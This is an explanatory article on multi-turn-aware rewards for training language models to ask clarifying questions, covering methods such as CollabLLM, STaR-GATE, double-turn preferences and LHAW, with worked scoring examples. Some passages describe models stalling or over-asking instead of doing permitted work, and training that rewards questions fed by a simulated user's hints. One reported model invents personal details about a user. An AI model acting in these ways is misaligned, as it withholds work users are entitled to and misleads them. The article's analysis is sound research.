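# Multi-turn-aware rewards for training language models to ask before acting

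## What is a multi-turn-aware reward?

A multi-turn-aware reward is a training score for a language model's reply that depends on how the conversation turns out after that reply. Developers of chat assistants first train a model to predict text. People or programs then score its replies, and further training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Usually the score depends only on the reply itself and is called a next-turn reward. The difference matters most when a user's request is vague. The model can guess what the user meant or ask, and any benefit from asking comes a turn or more later. *COLLABLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term. The idea of scoring an action by what follows from it is much older and is used throughout reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards.

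*When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) begins with a person who walks into a room full of jackets and asks, "What size is that jacket?" An assistant might reply that the jacket is a medium, or it might ask whether the person means the one on the left or the one on the right. The second response is a clarifying question, a question to the user whose answer could change what the model does next.

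Suppose a judge has to pick the better reply from these few lines alone. The judge doesn't know which jacket the person meant, so can't mark "medium" as wrong, but can see that one reply gives an answer and the other does not. Raters in preference training are normally in this position, since they read a conversation so far and rank candidates for the assistant's next turn. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) speculate that this leads raters to favour a complete answer that presumes too much, because a question looks unfinished. They did not test human raters.

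Other work gives the suggestion some support. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, searched UltraFeedback, a set of paired replies for preference training, and found a question, clarifying or not, in 13.77% of the preferred replies and 18.35% of the rejected ones. When they trained a small model on those pairs, its agreement with human counsellors about when to clarify fell as the training went on. In *Diverging Preferences*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), language models acting as judges scored replies to underspecified prompts. Replies that asked for clarification averaged 6.94 out of 10, against 8.48 for replies that set out several possible readings and answered each. That comparison doesn't test a question against a single guess. Six cases in a public benchmark, where one model asked and others answered, come closer. The asking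 reply lost five of them, but the sample is very small. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, gave underspecified queries from real users to seven models that had come out of such training, from small open ones to frontier systems, and fewer than 11% of the queries drew a question.

### The formal picture

The person in the room has one particular jacket in mind. What the user wants is called the hidden intent, and the model never sees it during training. The conversation history is everything both sides have written so far. The policy is the model being trained, treated as a rule that uses the history to choose the next reply or action.

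Sampling thousands of conversations with real people would cost too much, so researchers use a simulated user to answer the model's questions. A simulated user is a program that has the hidden intent and writes the user's turns. Most often it is a general assistant model prompted to act as a user (a role-played simulated user), and sometimes it is a model fine-tuned on what real users wrote (a trained simulated user). Khebour and Krishnaswamy use something simpler, a script that looks up the true answer to each question. When the conversation ends, a scorer compares the result with the hidden intent and issues the final reward.

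Write *h* for the history, *m* for the model's reply, *g* for the hidden intent, *f* for the rest of the conversation and *R* for the final reward. The multi-turn-aware reward of the reply is then

MR(*m* | *h*, *g*) = E[ *R*(*h*, *m*, *f* | *g*) ],

where E stands for the average over all the ways the conversation might continue. A next-turn reward is a function of *h* and *m* alone. The continuation *f* contains the user's answers and also the model's own later replies, so the value of a question depends partly on the policy that asks it. If the model would ignore the answer, or could not make use of it, the question is worth nothing however well it probes the ambiguity.

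Conversations branch too much to compute that average exactly, so training programs estimate it from rollouts. A rollout is one sampled continuation of the conversation, in which the simulated user answers, the policy replies, and the exchange continues until it ends or reaches a fixed limit. The estimate is the average score of several rollouts from the same point.

An outcome reward is a score for the final result, such as a correct answer or code that passes its tests. For example, in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026), a model plays Twenty Questions with a simulated user. It earns the reward if it names the secret word within 20 turns and scores zero otherwise.

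Credit assignment means deciding how much each turn contributed to the final result. A win after fourteen questions does not show which questions narrowed the possibilities and which wasted a turn. *EIBench* (2026), a benchmark for conversations about a user's emotions, similarly notes that a single final reward cannot distinguish helpful turns from harmful ones.

Two learning algorithms use scores to update the model. One, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains a model on pairs of replies to the same prompt, making the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) presented it as a way to learn from preferences without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. DPO doesn't specify where the preferences come from, so it can teach a model to guess or to ask, depending on how much of the later conversation was considered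 when ranking the replies.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group average. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) defines an attempt's advantage as its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in an attempt receives the same advantage, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

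### A worked example

Applied to the jacket example, Khebour and Krishnaswamy's scoring gives the model +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and subtracts 0.1 for each question the model asks. Assume that the person's reply always settles which jacket is meant, and that the model then answers correctly.

Let *p* be the probability that a guess is right. Guessing earns +1 with probability *p* and −1 with probability 1 − *p*, which averages 2*p* − 1. Asking earns 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 regardless of *p*. Asking therefore earns a higher average reward only when 2*p* − 1 < 0.9, or *p* < 0.95.

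| Chance that the guess is right | Average result of guessing | Result of asking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (four equally likely jackets) | −0.5 | 0.9 | ask |
| 0.50 (two equally likely jackets) | 0 | 0.9 | ask |
| 0.90 | 0.8 | 0.9 | ask |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.9 | neither |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.9 | guess |

If scoring stops after the next reply, the question scores −0.1, because it has incurred the 0.1 penalty but has not yet produced an answer. The guess still averages 2*p* − 1, which is higher than −0.1 for any *p* above 0.45. So when *p* is between 0.45 and 0.95, the guess scores higher even though asking would end better. At *p* = 0.9, the guess scores 0.8 either way, while the question scores −0.1 with the cut-off and 0.9 over the full conversation.

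That calculation favors next-turn scoring because it assumes the scorer knows the hidden intent. A judge that doesn't know it gives "medium" about the same score whether the room holds two jackets or twenty. Wu and colleagues show both failures with a single coding request. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred a reply that guessed the user's requirements to one that asked about them. A correctness check on the immediate reply gave both zero, because the guess was wrong and the question contained no solution. Scores that followed the conversation two or three turns further put the question well ahead.

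The same figures can be used to define two faults. Under-asking is answering or acting when a question would have improved the expected result enough to justify the user's effort, as when a model guesses between two equally likely jackets. Over-asking is asking when the expected improvement is too small to justify that effort. At *p* = 0.99, for example, a question raises the expected score for the answer by 0.02 but carries a penalty of 0.1. A model that always asked would often over-ask, because 1,701 of the 2,483 test episodes that Khebour and Krishnaswamy built from shopping dialogues needed no question. Stalling is a separate behavior in which the model uses questions to put off work it could already do.

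Training by imitation has trouble teaching a model when to ask. Khebour and Krishnaswamy point out that a model trained to copy an expert's decisions receives the same correction for an unneeded question as for a wrong answer, because each is one mismatch with the expert. Under their scoring, an unneeded question loses 0.1 and a wrong answer loses 2. The copied decisions also stay the same when the penalty for asking changes, even though the best decisions change. Raising the penalty to 0.5 would lower the break-even point from 0.95 to 0.75. The break-even point would also fall if the user's reply sometimes failed to resolve the question.

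### Three ways to credit a question

When the score is computed after the result is known, some of the credit for that result has to be assigned to the earlier question. Suppose there are two jackets of the same brand, one on the left and one on the right, and the model can't see the brands. It asks about the brand, which doesn't distinguish the jackets, then asks about left and right, and then answers correctly. The conversation earns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Existing methods treat the wasted question about the brand in three ways.

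Crediting by simulated future turns means running several rollouts of the conversation from just after a reply and giving the reply their average score. Microsoft's *CollabLLM*, a plain-language account of Wu and colleagues' method, describes this procedure. Starting from the original request, the brand question leads to a score of 0.8 at best and the left-or-right question to 0.9, so comparing them can show that the brand question is wasteful. But a wrong answer changes a rollout's score by 2, twenty times the gap between the questions. If the model sometimes errs after asking, detecting that gap takes many rollouts, each of which requires simulating more conversation. The double-turn preferences of Zhang, Knox and Choi extend only one exchange ahead, while CollabLLM simulates several.

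Another group of methods credits a question by the result of the whole conversation. The model plays out complete conversations, and every turn it takes in a conversation receives that conversation's score. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains agents this way, using GRPO on groups of these conversations with a fixed simulated user. The training update excludes the simulated user's words, so the model learns only from its own turns. The brand question and the left-or-right question receive identical credit because they belong to the same successful conversation. The method can detect an unnecessary question only when other conversations in the group reach the answer with one question fewer.

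In a group of four attempts at the two-jackets example, suppose two ask the useful question and answer correctly, receiving 0.9 each, while one guesses correctly for 1 and one guesses wrong for −1. The mean is 0.45 and the standard deviation is about 0.84, so the advantages are +0.54 for each attempt that asked, +0.66 for the correct guess and −1.73 for the wrong one. The correct guess is encouraged most, but guessing is still discouraged overall because the wrong guess has a larger negative advantage. If both guesses had been correct, the group would have favored guessing over asking, so the average is reliable only over many groups.

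*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) cites another limitation of such comparisons. They effectively judge individual steps only when the attempts share the same opening turns, and conversations with clarifying questions rarely do, because different questions get different replies.

The remaining approach rewards each question separately. Often this is an information-gain reward, a score based on how much the user's reply changes the model's predictions or beliefs. The question about left and right would get a reward before the conversation ended, and the question about the brand would get none. The drawback is that a reply can be informative without helping with the task. If the model asks whether the jacket is a gift, it might learn a good deal about the person but nothing about which jacket to look up. Khebour and Krishnaswamy avoid this problem by giving their model an estimate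 of how much each question is expected to reveal, while rewarding it only for the task. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* scores each question by the number of missing details the user's reply supplies, plus the average result of continuations sampled from that point.

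## How are training tasks built so that the model has something to ask about?

Any method for crediting a model's questions needs requests that leave out something the model has to know, and a record of the user's hidden intent. Most existing data doesn't provide both. A typical benchmark problem states everything in one message, and logs of real chats rarely record what the user had in mind. Researchers therefore collect several answers to the same question, remove details from complete tasks, give the simulated user hidden preferences, or offer a list of objects, only one of which the user means.

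### Questions with more than one answer

Some questions are ambiguous by accident. For *AmbigQA*, Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) paid crowdworkers to search Wikipedia for every plausible answer to 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google. When workers found more than one answer, they rewrote the question once for each, changing as few words as possible. One person asked how many sacks (tackles of the opposing quarterback) the American football player Clay Matthews made in his career. Two players have that name, and the answer is 69.5 for Clay Matthews Jr. and 91.5 for Clay Matthews III.

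Each rewritten question in AmbigQA can serve as a hidden intent. To build their double-turn preferences, Zhang and colleagues turn every annotated answer into a separate simulated user. Asking which Clay Matthews the user means can then satisfy both users, while a guess satisfies at most one. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) calls AmbigQA the standard in research on ambiguity and clarification, although Min and colleagues designed it for systems that list all the answers at once.

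The annotations are incomplete. When two workers annotated the same development questions, their answers matched with an F1 score of 60.8, where 100 would be full agreement. Only one worker annotated each training question, and nobody checked the result. Some questions marked as clear must therefore have a second meaning that the worker missed, and a model that asks about it in training will lose reward for a sensible question.

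Annotators can also create the ambiguity on purpose. In *PACIFIC*, Deng, Lei and colleagues (2022) had finance postgraduates turn questions about company reports into conversations. If a question named several things, the annotator could drop one. For example, a question about write-offs of lease and loan receivables became "What were the write-offs in December 2019?" A second annotator, playing the assistant, asked which portfolio segment the user meant, and the dropped words became the user's next turn.

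In Abg-CoQA, another dataset of this type, the model gets a passage, one or two earlier turns and a question. According to *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025), the ambiguous questions have 2.21 answers on average, and most are ambiguous because a word could refer to more than one thing. For example, if a passage mentioned two sisters, "How old was she?" would have two answers.

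The type of ambiguity in the training questions affects what the model can learn. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) separates questions that are vague on their face, such as "Who won?", from questions that only someone who knows the subject would recognize as ambiguous. The only sensible reply to "Who won?" is a general request for more detail. To ask a good clarifying question about Clay Matthews, for example, the model has to know that two people have that name. A training set full of questions like "Who won?" would probably teach a model to spot short questions and ask for more detail.

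### Complete tasks with details removed

Existing benchmarks contain thousands of complete tasks with scorers. If a researcher removes a detail from a task, the original text serves as the hidden intent and the scorer still works. CollabLLM's writing, coding and mathematics tasks also start from a full goal that only the simulated user sees.

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split complete instructions into pieces. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour while 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to reach 60. The split version opens with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" Later messages give the rate, the target and the melting. A model that answers before the melting is mentioned will give three hours instead of five.

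The researchers count a split as valid if it keeps all the needed information, the first piece states the overall aim, the other pieces make sense in any order, each piece carries a single fact, and the wording stays close to the original. A language model finds the pieces and rewrites them. A program then checks whether the split lost anything by running three versions ten times each: the original instruction, the pieces joined into one message, and the joined pieces in shuffled order. It keeps the item only if both joined versions score at least 80% as high as the original. Finally, the researchers read and edit every item by hand.

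Laban and Hayashi used 600 such instructions to test 15 models. Performance fell by 39% on average when the pieces arrived over several turns. When the pieces were joined in one message, performance was 95.1% of the original level, so the rewording explains little of the drop. The models tended to assume missing details, propose a solution early and then keep relying on it.

The simulated user in this setup releases up to one piece per turn whether or not the model asks for it, so a model could do well by waiting. For the setup to reward asking during training, the user would have to withhold each piece until the model asks for it.

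### LHAW: removing details from long tasks

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by using tools. Their 285 items come from the benchmarks TheAgentCompany (simulated office work), SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) and MCP-Atlas (use of many different tools). They kept only tasks on which agents did reasonably well with full instructions, so that if an agent later failed with a detail missing, the missing detail was probably the cause.

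A language model marks the removable pieces of each instruction and sorts them into goals, constraints, inputs and context. It gives each piece two scores of 0, 0.5 or 1. Criticality measures how badly the task fails if the agent uses a wrong value, and guessability measures how easily the agent could recover the right one. The priority for removal is

priority = criticality × (1 − guessability).

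An output filename that the agent must be told would have criticality 1 and guessability 0, so its priority would be 1. An input file that the agent could find by listing a folder would have guessability 0.5, which halves the priority.

The pipeline can delete a piece or replace it with either vague words such as "the file" or a generic phrase such as "appropriate format". In a trial on 233 office-task candidates, agents succeeded on 29.6% after deletion and 19.2% after vague replacement. Pu and colleagues suggest that a vague phrase encourages agents to make a confident wrong assumption, while a deletion can leave a gap they notice. The released items use only deletion, with one or two pieces removed from each.

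The pipeline then checks each removal by having agents attempt the shortened task several times.

| What happens in the trials | Label |
|---|---|
| Every attempt fails | outcome-critical |
| Some attempts succeed and the end states differ | divergent |
| Every attempt reaches the same successful end state | benign |
| Every attempt fails by the original scorer, but all reach the same result and it satisfies the shortened request | new task, discarded |

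The last row covers removals that change the request without making it unclear. "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" becomes "Find me all users", which is a different task and leaves nothing to ask about. A language model judges whether a candidate belongs in this row. Of the 233 office candidates with deletions, 146 were outcome-critical, 54 were divergent, 15 were benign and 18 were new tasks.

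Pu and colleagues then gave five frontier models the shortened tasks, with and without a tool for asking a simulated user questions. They counted a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. On MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5 solved all of the full tasks, 47% of the shortened ones without the user, and 78% with the user. On the outcome-critical items, its success rate rose from 14% without the user to 70% with the user. The 14% is low partly because items are labeled outcome-critical when agents fail on them.

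The models differed widely in how often they asked. On the software repairs, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of attempts, and its score rose from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11%, and its score stayed at 79%. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. On the office tasks, no model's score rose by more than about 7 points. The asking rates probably overstate how often the models would ask unprompted, because the instructions included a warning that the task "may be missing critical information".

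LHAW is a benchmark, and Pu and colleagues leave training on such items to future work. The same pipeline could produce training items because it already stores the full task, the missing value and the original scorer.

### Hidden preferences

Some requests are vague because they depend on the user's tastes or circumstances, which no complete version of the request ever listed. If a user asks for a week of dinner plans, for example, the simulated user's brief might describe a vegetarian who cooks for two and has no oven. In UserBench, as Pu and colleagues describe it, simulated users similarly start with an underspecified goal and reveal their preferences bit by bit.

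Many different plans could suit this user, so the scorer has to check a plan against each preference or use a language model as a judge. The briefs also have to vary. If the user is vegetarian in nearly every training brief, the model can learn to plan vegetarian meals by default without asking. One remedy is to pair the same request with several briefs that call for different plans, so no single default scores well on all of them.

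### A list of candidates

In some tasks, such as Khebour and Krishnaswamy's shopping scenes, the model can see all the possibilities and only has to find out which one the user means. This helps training because a researcher can calculate how many questions the task needs.

A task might require the model to find the jacket a user wants among eight, one for each combination of red or blue, plain or striped, and left or right rack. If the user answers only yes or no, the model can't count on any question to rule out more than half of the remaining jackets. Three well-chosen questions always identify the jacket, but two may not, because two yes-or-no answers have only four possible combinations. In general, the model needs log₂ *n* questions, rounded up, to be certain of identifying one of *n* candidates.

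Under Khebour and Krishnaswamy's scoring, an immediate guess averages −0.75. A guess after one question averages −0.6, and after two, −0.2. After three, the answer is certain and the score is 0.7. The first question adds only 0.15 if the model guesses right after it, but asking all three adds 1.45. A score based only on the next exchange would therefore undervalue the first question.

Knowing how many questions a task requires also lets a researcher tell wasted questions from necessary ones, which is harder with open-ended requests. QuestBench, another benchmark that Pu and colleagues describe, fixes the number at one by leaving out exactly one variable from each reasoning problem. In *A Small Model Asks Better* (2026), annotators saw several places of the same type and wrote questions that could fit any of them, such as one about "the park's opening hours". Those items also come with a list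 of the places the question could mean, but not with the number of questions needed.

### What makes an item usable

The missing detail has to change the result, because otherwise asking about it is over-asking. Agents do well on LHAW's benign items without asking. Opus 4.5, for example, solved 90% of those from MCP-Atlas.

The model also shouldn't be able to guess the detail or look it up. One LHAW item removes the instruction to calculate each employee's total earnings, but the shortened request still asks for a spreadsheet with a column headed "Total Earnings", so an agent can infer the missing instruction. How guessable a detail is also depends on the agent. Without the simulated user, Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% of the software items labelled outcome-critical, and GPT-5.2 solved none. It is therefore worth repeating the trials with the model in training, since a label based on a weaker model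 may no longer hold.

Once an agent receives the detail, it must be able to finish the task. AmbigQA often fails this requirement when models have to answer from memory. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* points out that a model may be uncertain because the question is ambiguous or because it lacks the knowledge to answer. Asking which Clay Matthews the user means won't help a model that doesn't know either player's record.

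The simulated user has to know the missing detail and give it only in reply to a relevant question. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* instructs its simulated user to address only the point the model asked about, to push back if the model just asks for more details, and never to state the answer, since that would let the model earn the reward without solving the task.

The simulated user must not only know the missing detail but also report it accurately. The same study trained one policy with a simulated user of 7 billion parameters and another with a simulated user of 3 billion. In a hand check of only eight cases, the larger simulated user's replies matched the hidden intent every time, while the smaller one's matched once. The policy trained with the larger simulated user learned to ask on 85.6% of ambiguous questions, compared with 46.2% for the other policy.

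### How many requests should be vague?

Training tasks have to include clear requests as well as vague ones, because otherwise the model is never trained on a case in which asking is a mistake. Some of the clear requests should look vague. For example, PACIFIC contains the question "How about that for EMEA?", which is unintelligible alone but clear after the turns before it. When vague tasks are made by removing details from complete ones, each is easy to compare with its clear original.

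*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* lists the share of ambiguous questions as 16% in PACIFIC, 22% in Abg-CoQA and 79% in AmbigNQ, the set of questions used for AmbigQA. The table shows how three simple strategies would score at each of these shares if every ambiguous request had two equally likely meanings, the model otherwise answered correctly, and scoring worked as in the jacket example.

| Training set | Vague requests | Never ask | Always ask | Ask only when vague |
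|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACIFIC | 16% | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.984 |
| Abg-CoQA | 22% | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.978 |
| AmbigNQ | 79% | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.921 |

On AmbigNQ's mix, a model that always asks scores only 0.021 lower than one that judges perfectly when to ask, so training gives little incentive to learn when a question is unnecessary. On PACIFIC's mix, the difference is four times as large.

A mix of mostly clear requests causes a different problem early in training, before the model can tell clear requests from vague ones. Asking a question at random raises the reward by an average of 0.06 on PACIFIC's mix, compared with 0.69 on AmbigNQ's. If the penalty per question were 0.2 instead of 0.1, asking at random on PACIFIC would lower the reward by an average of 0.04. Training could then stop the model from asking before it had learned which requests were vague.

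One result fits this account. The policy in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* never asked for clarification before reinforcement learning. After training on PACIFIC with a reward for the final answer alone, it asked on 8.7% of ambiguous questions and 3.5% of clear ones. With added rewards for asking at the right time and for useful questions, the rates were 87.3% and 26.0%. But no run changed the training mix, so the low rate with the answer-only reward may have had other causes.

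The shares depend on how one counts. PACIFIC's training set has 1,872 clarifying turns out of 15,087, or 12.4%, while the 16% figure matches its development set. In Abg-CoQA, 741 of 6,468 training examples are ambiguous, or 11.5%. For AmbigNQ, Min and colleagues report that 47% of the 10,036 training questions are ambiguous. The 79% figure accompanies a list of 19,244 training items, almost twice as many, so it may count a question once for each of its meanings. Counting that way would raise the share to roughly 72% and explain most of the gap.

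### One item from start to finish

An office task that Pu and colleagues use as an example can be adapted into a training item.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Full task | In a spreadsheet of survey counts, copy the "unformatted" sheet to a new "formatted" sheet. Color the header cells sky blue (#87CEEB), center every value and leave the original sheet alone. |
| Removed detail | Sky blue (#87CEEB) |
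| Vague request | The same text, but with "change the background color of the header cells" |
| Private brief | The user wants #87CEEB and gives it if asked about the color. If asked about anything the full task doesn't settle, the user has no preference. If asked only for "more details", the user asks what the assistant needs to know. |
| Scoring rule | +1 if the header color is exactly #87CEEB, every value is centered and the original sheet is unchanged; otherwise −1. Subtract 0.1 for each question. |
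| Clear twin | The full task, with the same scoring rule |

Before using the item, a researcher would run the agent several times on the full task, on the vague request alone, and on the vague request with the color supplied. The item is usable if the agent usually succeeds on the full task and when it has the color, but fails on the vague request alone. The researcher should also check whether another file in the folder reveals the color, and read the vague request, since the deletion may have changed more than intended. Pu and colleagues' own version with the color deleted also removes the centering, and leaves an instruction to make sure all cell values "are in their cells".

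When the request is vague, an agent that guesses the color almost always gets −1, while one that asks and then does the job gets 0.9. When the request is the clear version, doing the job immediately earns 1 and asking first earns 0.9. These rewards assume that the scorer accepts only one exact shade. If the real user would be happy with any pale color, and the agent picks one 96% of the time without asking, then asking the same question for the same 0.1 penalty is over-asking.

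## How can a question be scored by the answer it makes possible?

The shortest way to score a clarifying question by the answer it leads to is to simulate one user reply, let the model answer, and compare that answer with the user's hidden intent.

### STaR-GATE

*STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) paired everyday requests, such as how to prepare for a job interview, with invented personas. One persona, Zara, is an astrophysicist at a research facility in the Andes. GPT-4 used the request and the persona to write a reference answer, in which it advised Zara to check her internet connection because the interview would probably be online. The model in training, a 7-billion-parameter version of Mistral, saw only the request and had to question a simulated user who knew both.

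For each pairing, the program ran ten conversations with up to three questions each. It gave every conversation the score

log *p*(*g* | *t*, *s*),

where *t* is the request, *s* is the conversation, *g* is GPT-4's reference answer and *p* is the probability that the original, untrained model assigns to that answer. Once Zara has mentioned the Andes, for example, advice about an internet connection becomes a more probable thing to write, so a question that draws out her location should score well. The program kept the best of the ten conversations, fine-tuned the original model on it, and used the result to run the next round.

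After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's final answers to the original model's on 72% of test tasks. Better questions explain only part of this improvement, and most of it seems to have come from making better use of the replies. When the original model wrote the final answers from both models' conversations, the trained model's conversations won 57% of comparisons after two rounds and 50% after three.

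The fine-tuning data had to include answers as well as questions. A version trained only on questions stopped answering and responded to Zara's replies with more questions. A version trained on GPT-4's reference answers learned to invent personal details, because those answers used facts the user had never mentioned. For example, it suggested that Zara rehearse with "your pet python, Nimbus". Andukuri and colleagues avoided both problems by fine-tuning on answers that the model itself wrote after the selected conversations.

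The method teaches a model what to ask but not when to ask. The prompt forbade the model to answer during the questioning, and the program set the number of questions in advance, so the model never had to choose between asking a question and answering directly.

### Double-turn preferences

Zhang and colleagues use a six-step procedure to build double-turn preferences, which rank clarifying questions and direct answers together by the result after one more exchange with the user.

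1. GPT-4 writes 8,000 example questions, and supervised training on them teaches a model to ask. Half of the examples distinguish the meanings that people found in AmbigQA questions. The other half distinguish conflicting answers that Llama 2 gave to the same question.
2. For each new request, the model writes six candidate questions, and a second model writes one direct answer.
3. The program creates one simulated user for each annotated answer to the request. Each user replies to every candidate question.
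4. A third model reads the request, the question and the reply, and gives a final answer.
5. Each question earns the share of users who got the answer they wanted. The direct answer earns the share of users it happens to satisfy.
6. The program pairs higher-scoring replies with lower-scoring ones and trains the model on the pairs with DPO. If a question and the direct answer tie, the direct answer wins.

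For a request with *k* users, the score in step 5 is

score = (1/*k*) × Σ match(*ŷᵢ*, *yᵢ*),

where *yᵢ* is the answer user *i* wants, *ŷᵢ* is the answer user *i* gets, and match is 1 if the two are the same and 0 otherwise. A direct answer gives every user the same *ŷ*.

In one test, three simulated users asked when the queen became queen of England, meaning Victoria, Elizabeth II and Anne respectively. A model trained with this method asked, "Which specific queen are you referring to?" After they replied, it answered 20 June 1837, 6 February 1952 and 8 March 1702. The first two answers matched the annotated dates. The third was marked wrong because the annotated date for Anne was 1 May 1707, when England and Scotland united, although she took the English throne on 8 March 1702.

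Suppose the same request came up in training, and the other candidates were a direct answer and a less useful question.

| Candidate | Victoria's user | Elizabeth II's user | Anne's user | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "6 February 1952" | wrong | right | wrong | 1/3 |
| "Which specific queen are you referring to?" | right | right | wrong | 2/3 |
| "Do you mean before or after 1800?" | wrong | right | wrong | 1/3 |

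The last question fails because the first two users both reply "after 1800", and the model then tells both of them 1952. DPO would learn from three pairs. In two of them, asking which queen the user means beats each of the alternatives. In the third, the direct answer beats the question about 1800 because of the tie rule.

This scoring gives each meaning the same weight, although most people who typed that request into Google probably meant Elizabeth II. If 90% meant Elizabeth and 5% meant each of the other two, the direct answer would satisfy 90% of people and the better question would satisfy 95%. Both would earn 0.8 under the scoring from the jacket example, which deducts 0.1 for asking a question. The double-turn score would still be 2/3 for the question and 1/3 for the direct answer.

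### Results on AmbigQA

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 1,960 AmbigQA questions. Of these, 1,172 were ambiguous, with an average of 3.7 answers each. GPT-4 played the users, and a filter discarded any of its replies that contained the answer the user wanted.

They measured success with F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's answers that are correct) with recall (the share of the annotated answers that the model gave). For the queen request, a single correct date has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/3, so its F1 is 0.5. Asking which queen and then getting two of the three dates right gives an F1 of 0.67. The table shows the results for Llama 3, with F1 out of 100.

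| Training | Model turns | Unambiguous | Ambiguous | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers only | 1 | 31.2 | 19.2 | 24.8 |
| Always asks, supervised training | 2 | 37.6 | 26.5 | 31.5 |
| Always asks, ordinary reward model | 2 | 36.2 | 26.7 | 30.9 |
| Always asks, probability of the right answers | 2 | 43.5 | 29.6 | 35.9 |
| Always asks, double-turn preferences | 2 | 42.9 | 31.7 | 36.5 |
| Free to ask or answer, supervised training | 1.40 | 35.3 | 23.5 | 28.2 |
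| Free to ask or answer, double-turn preferences | 1.57 | 35.2 | 25.1 | 29.1 |

The ordinary reward model was trained on 3.8 million preferences over single replies. When it ranked the candidate questions, Llama 3 did slightly worse than with supervised training alone. The rankings helped Llama 2 and Gemma, but double-turn preferences beat them on all three models by 4.4 to 5.6 points. Because every candidate was a question, this comparison shows that single-turn scores are poor at picking the more useful question. It doesn't test whether they rate guesses above questions, the bias that Zhang and colleagues suspected.

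The fourth row scores a question by the probability of the right answers after the users' replies, much as STaR-GATE does. This score came within a point of double-turn preferences on Llama 3 but was 5.6 points behind on Llama 2. The user benefits only if the model gives the right answer, and a reply can make that answer more probable without making the model give it.

### Why always asking scored highest

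F1 has no penalty for an extra turn, so asking a question lowers the score only if it leads to a worse answer. A single direct answer also has low recall when a request has several meanings. Letting the direct-answer model give as many answers as a question had meanings raised its score on ambiguous questions only from 19.2 to 20.2.

Neither reason explains why asking also helped on unambiguous questions, which have only one answer. Asking raised F1 on these from 31.2 to 42.9. The improvement from supervised training to double-turn preferences was about as large on unambiguous questions (5.3 points) as on ambiguous ones (5.2), and Llama 2 and Gemma showed the same pattern. If the training had mainly taught the models to resolve ambiguity, scores on the ambiguous questions should have improved more.

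The examples suggest the simulated users were giving hints. One user asked when the film *Sea of Monsters* came out. The direct-answer model said 26 March 2010, while the model that asks questions first asked whether the user meant a film from 2013 or one from 2022. The simulated user chose 2013, and the model then gave the right date, 7 August 2013. A real person might not have known the year. In another example, the user asked how many islands the Federated States of Micronesia has, and replied to a question by mentioning "all the islands and islets". The model's answer changed from 600 to the annotated "607 islands and islet". The filter passed both replies because neither contained the full answer.

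Training on this data also rewarded such questions. Only about 10% of the training questions in this source had more than one distinct annotated answer. For the rest, the program had a single simulated user, so a clarifying question scored higher than the direct answer whenever the direct answer was wrong and the user's reply led the model to the right one, whether or not the request was ambiguous. Meanings the annotators missed seem unlikely to account for a gain of almost 12 points.

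Later work gives more reason to doubt that a gain of that size comes from disambiguation. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* gave models the AmbigQA questions with the intended meaning already written in, which is the most that a clarifying question could reveal about the meaning. Accuracy rose from 59.1% to 68.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash but only from 33.1% to 33.7% for Qwen3-8B. The measures differ, but this small model gained far less than the 11.7 points that Llama 3 gained overall by asking.

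### When the model could choose

When trained on double-turn preferences, the model that could either ask or answer asked for clarification on 57% of the questions and scored 29.1. The supervised version asked on 40% and scored 28.2, so some of that small gain may come from asking more often.

Sending a random 57% of the questions to the model that always asks and the rest to the direct-answer model would average about 0.57 × 36.5 + 0.43 × 24.8 = 31.5, which is better than the model that learned both skills. That model seems to have lost more from worse questions and answers than it gained from choosing when to ask.

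Its choices agreed with the human labels of ambiguity 54.0% of the time, only slightly more often than random choices at the same rate, which agreed 51.1% of the time. But those labels don't show whether the model knows the answers well enough for a question to help. On Llama 2, Zhang and colleagues also trained a separate classifier to predict the human labels. It agreed with them more often than the double-turn model did, 59.0% against 53.7%, yet using its decisions gave a slightly lower F1, 23.9 against 24.3. They attribute this to the double-turn model asking more often when it could use the reply, but a difference of 0.4 points is weak evidence for that.

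### ACT: contrasting asking with answering

A model may notice an ambiguity and still not ask about it, as *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports on AmbigQA. One response is to train the model to choose between asking and answering. *Learning to Clarify* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) does this with action-based contrastive self-training (ACT), which starts from recorded conversations whose assistant turns are labelled "clarify" or "answer".

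Each preference pair contains the recorded turn, which is preferred, and a losing turn written by Gemini Ultra. If the recorded turn asks a clarifying question, the losing turn answers directly, and vice versa. For example, suppose a user asks for a company's total liabilities, and the financial table covers 2018 and 2019. If the recorded turn asks which year the user means, the losing turn might give the 2019 figure.

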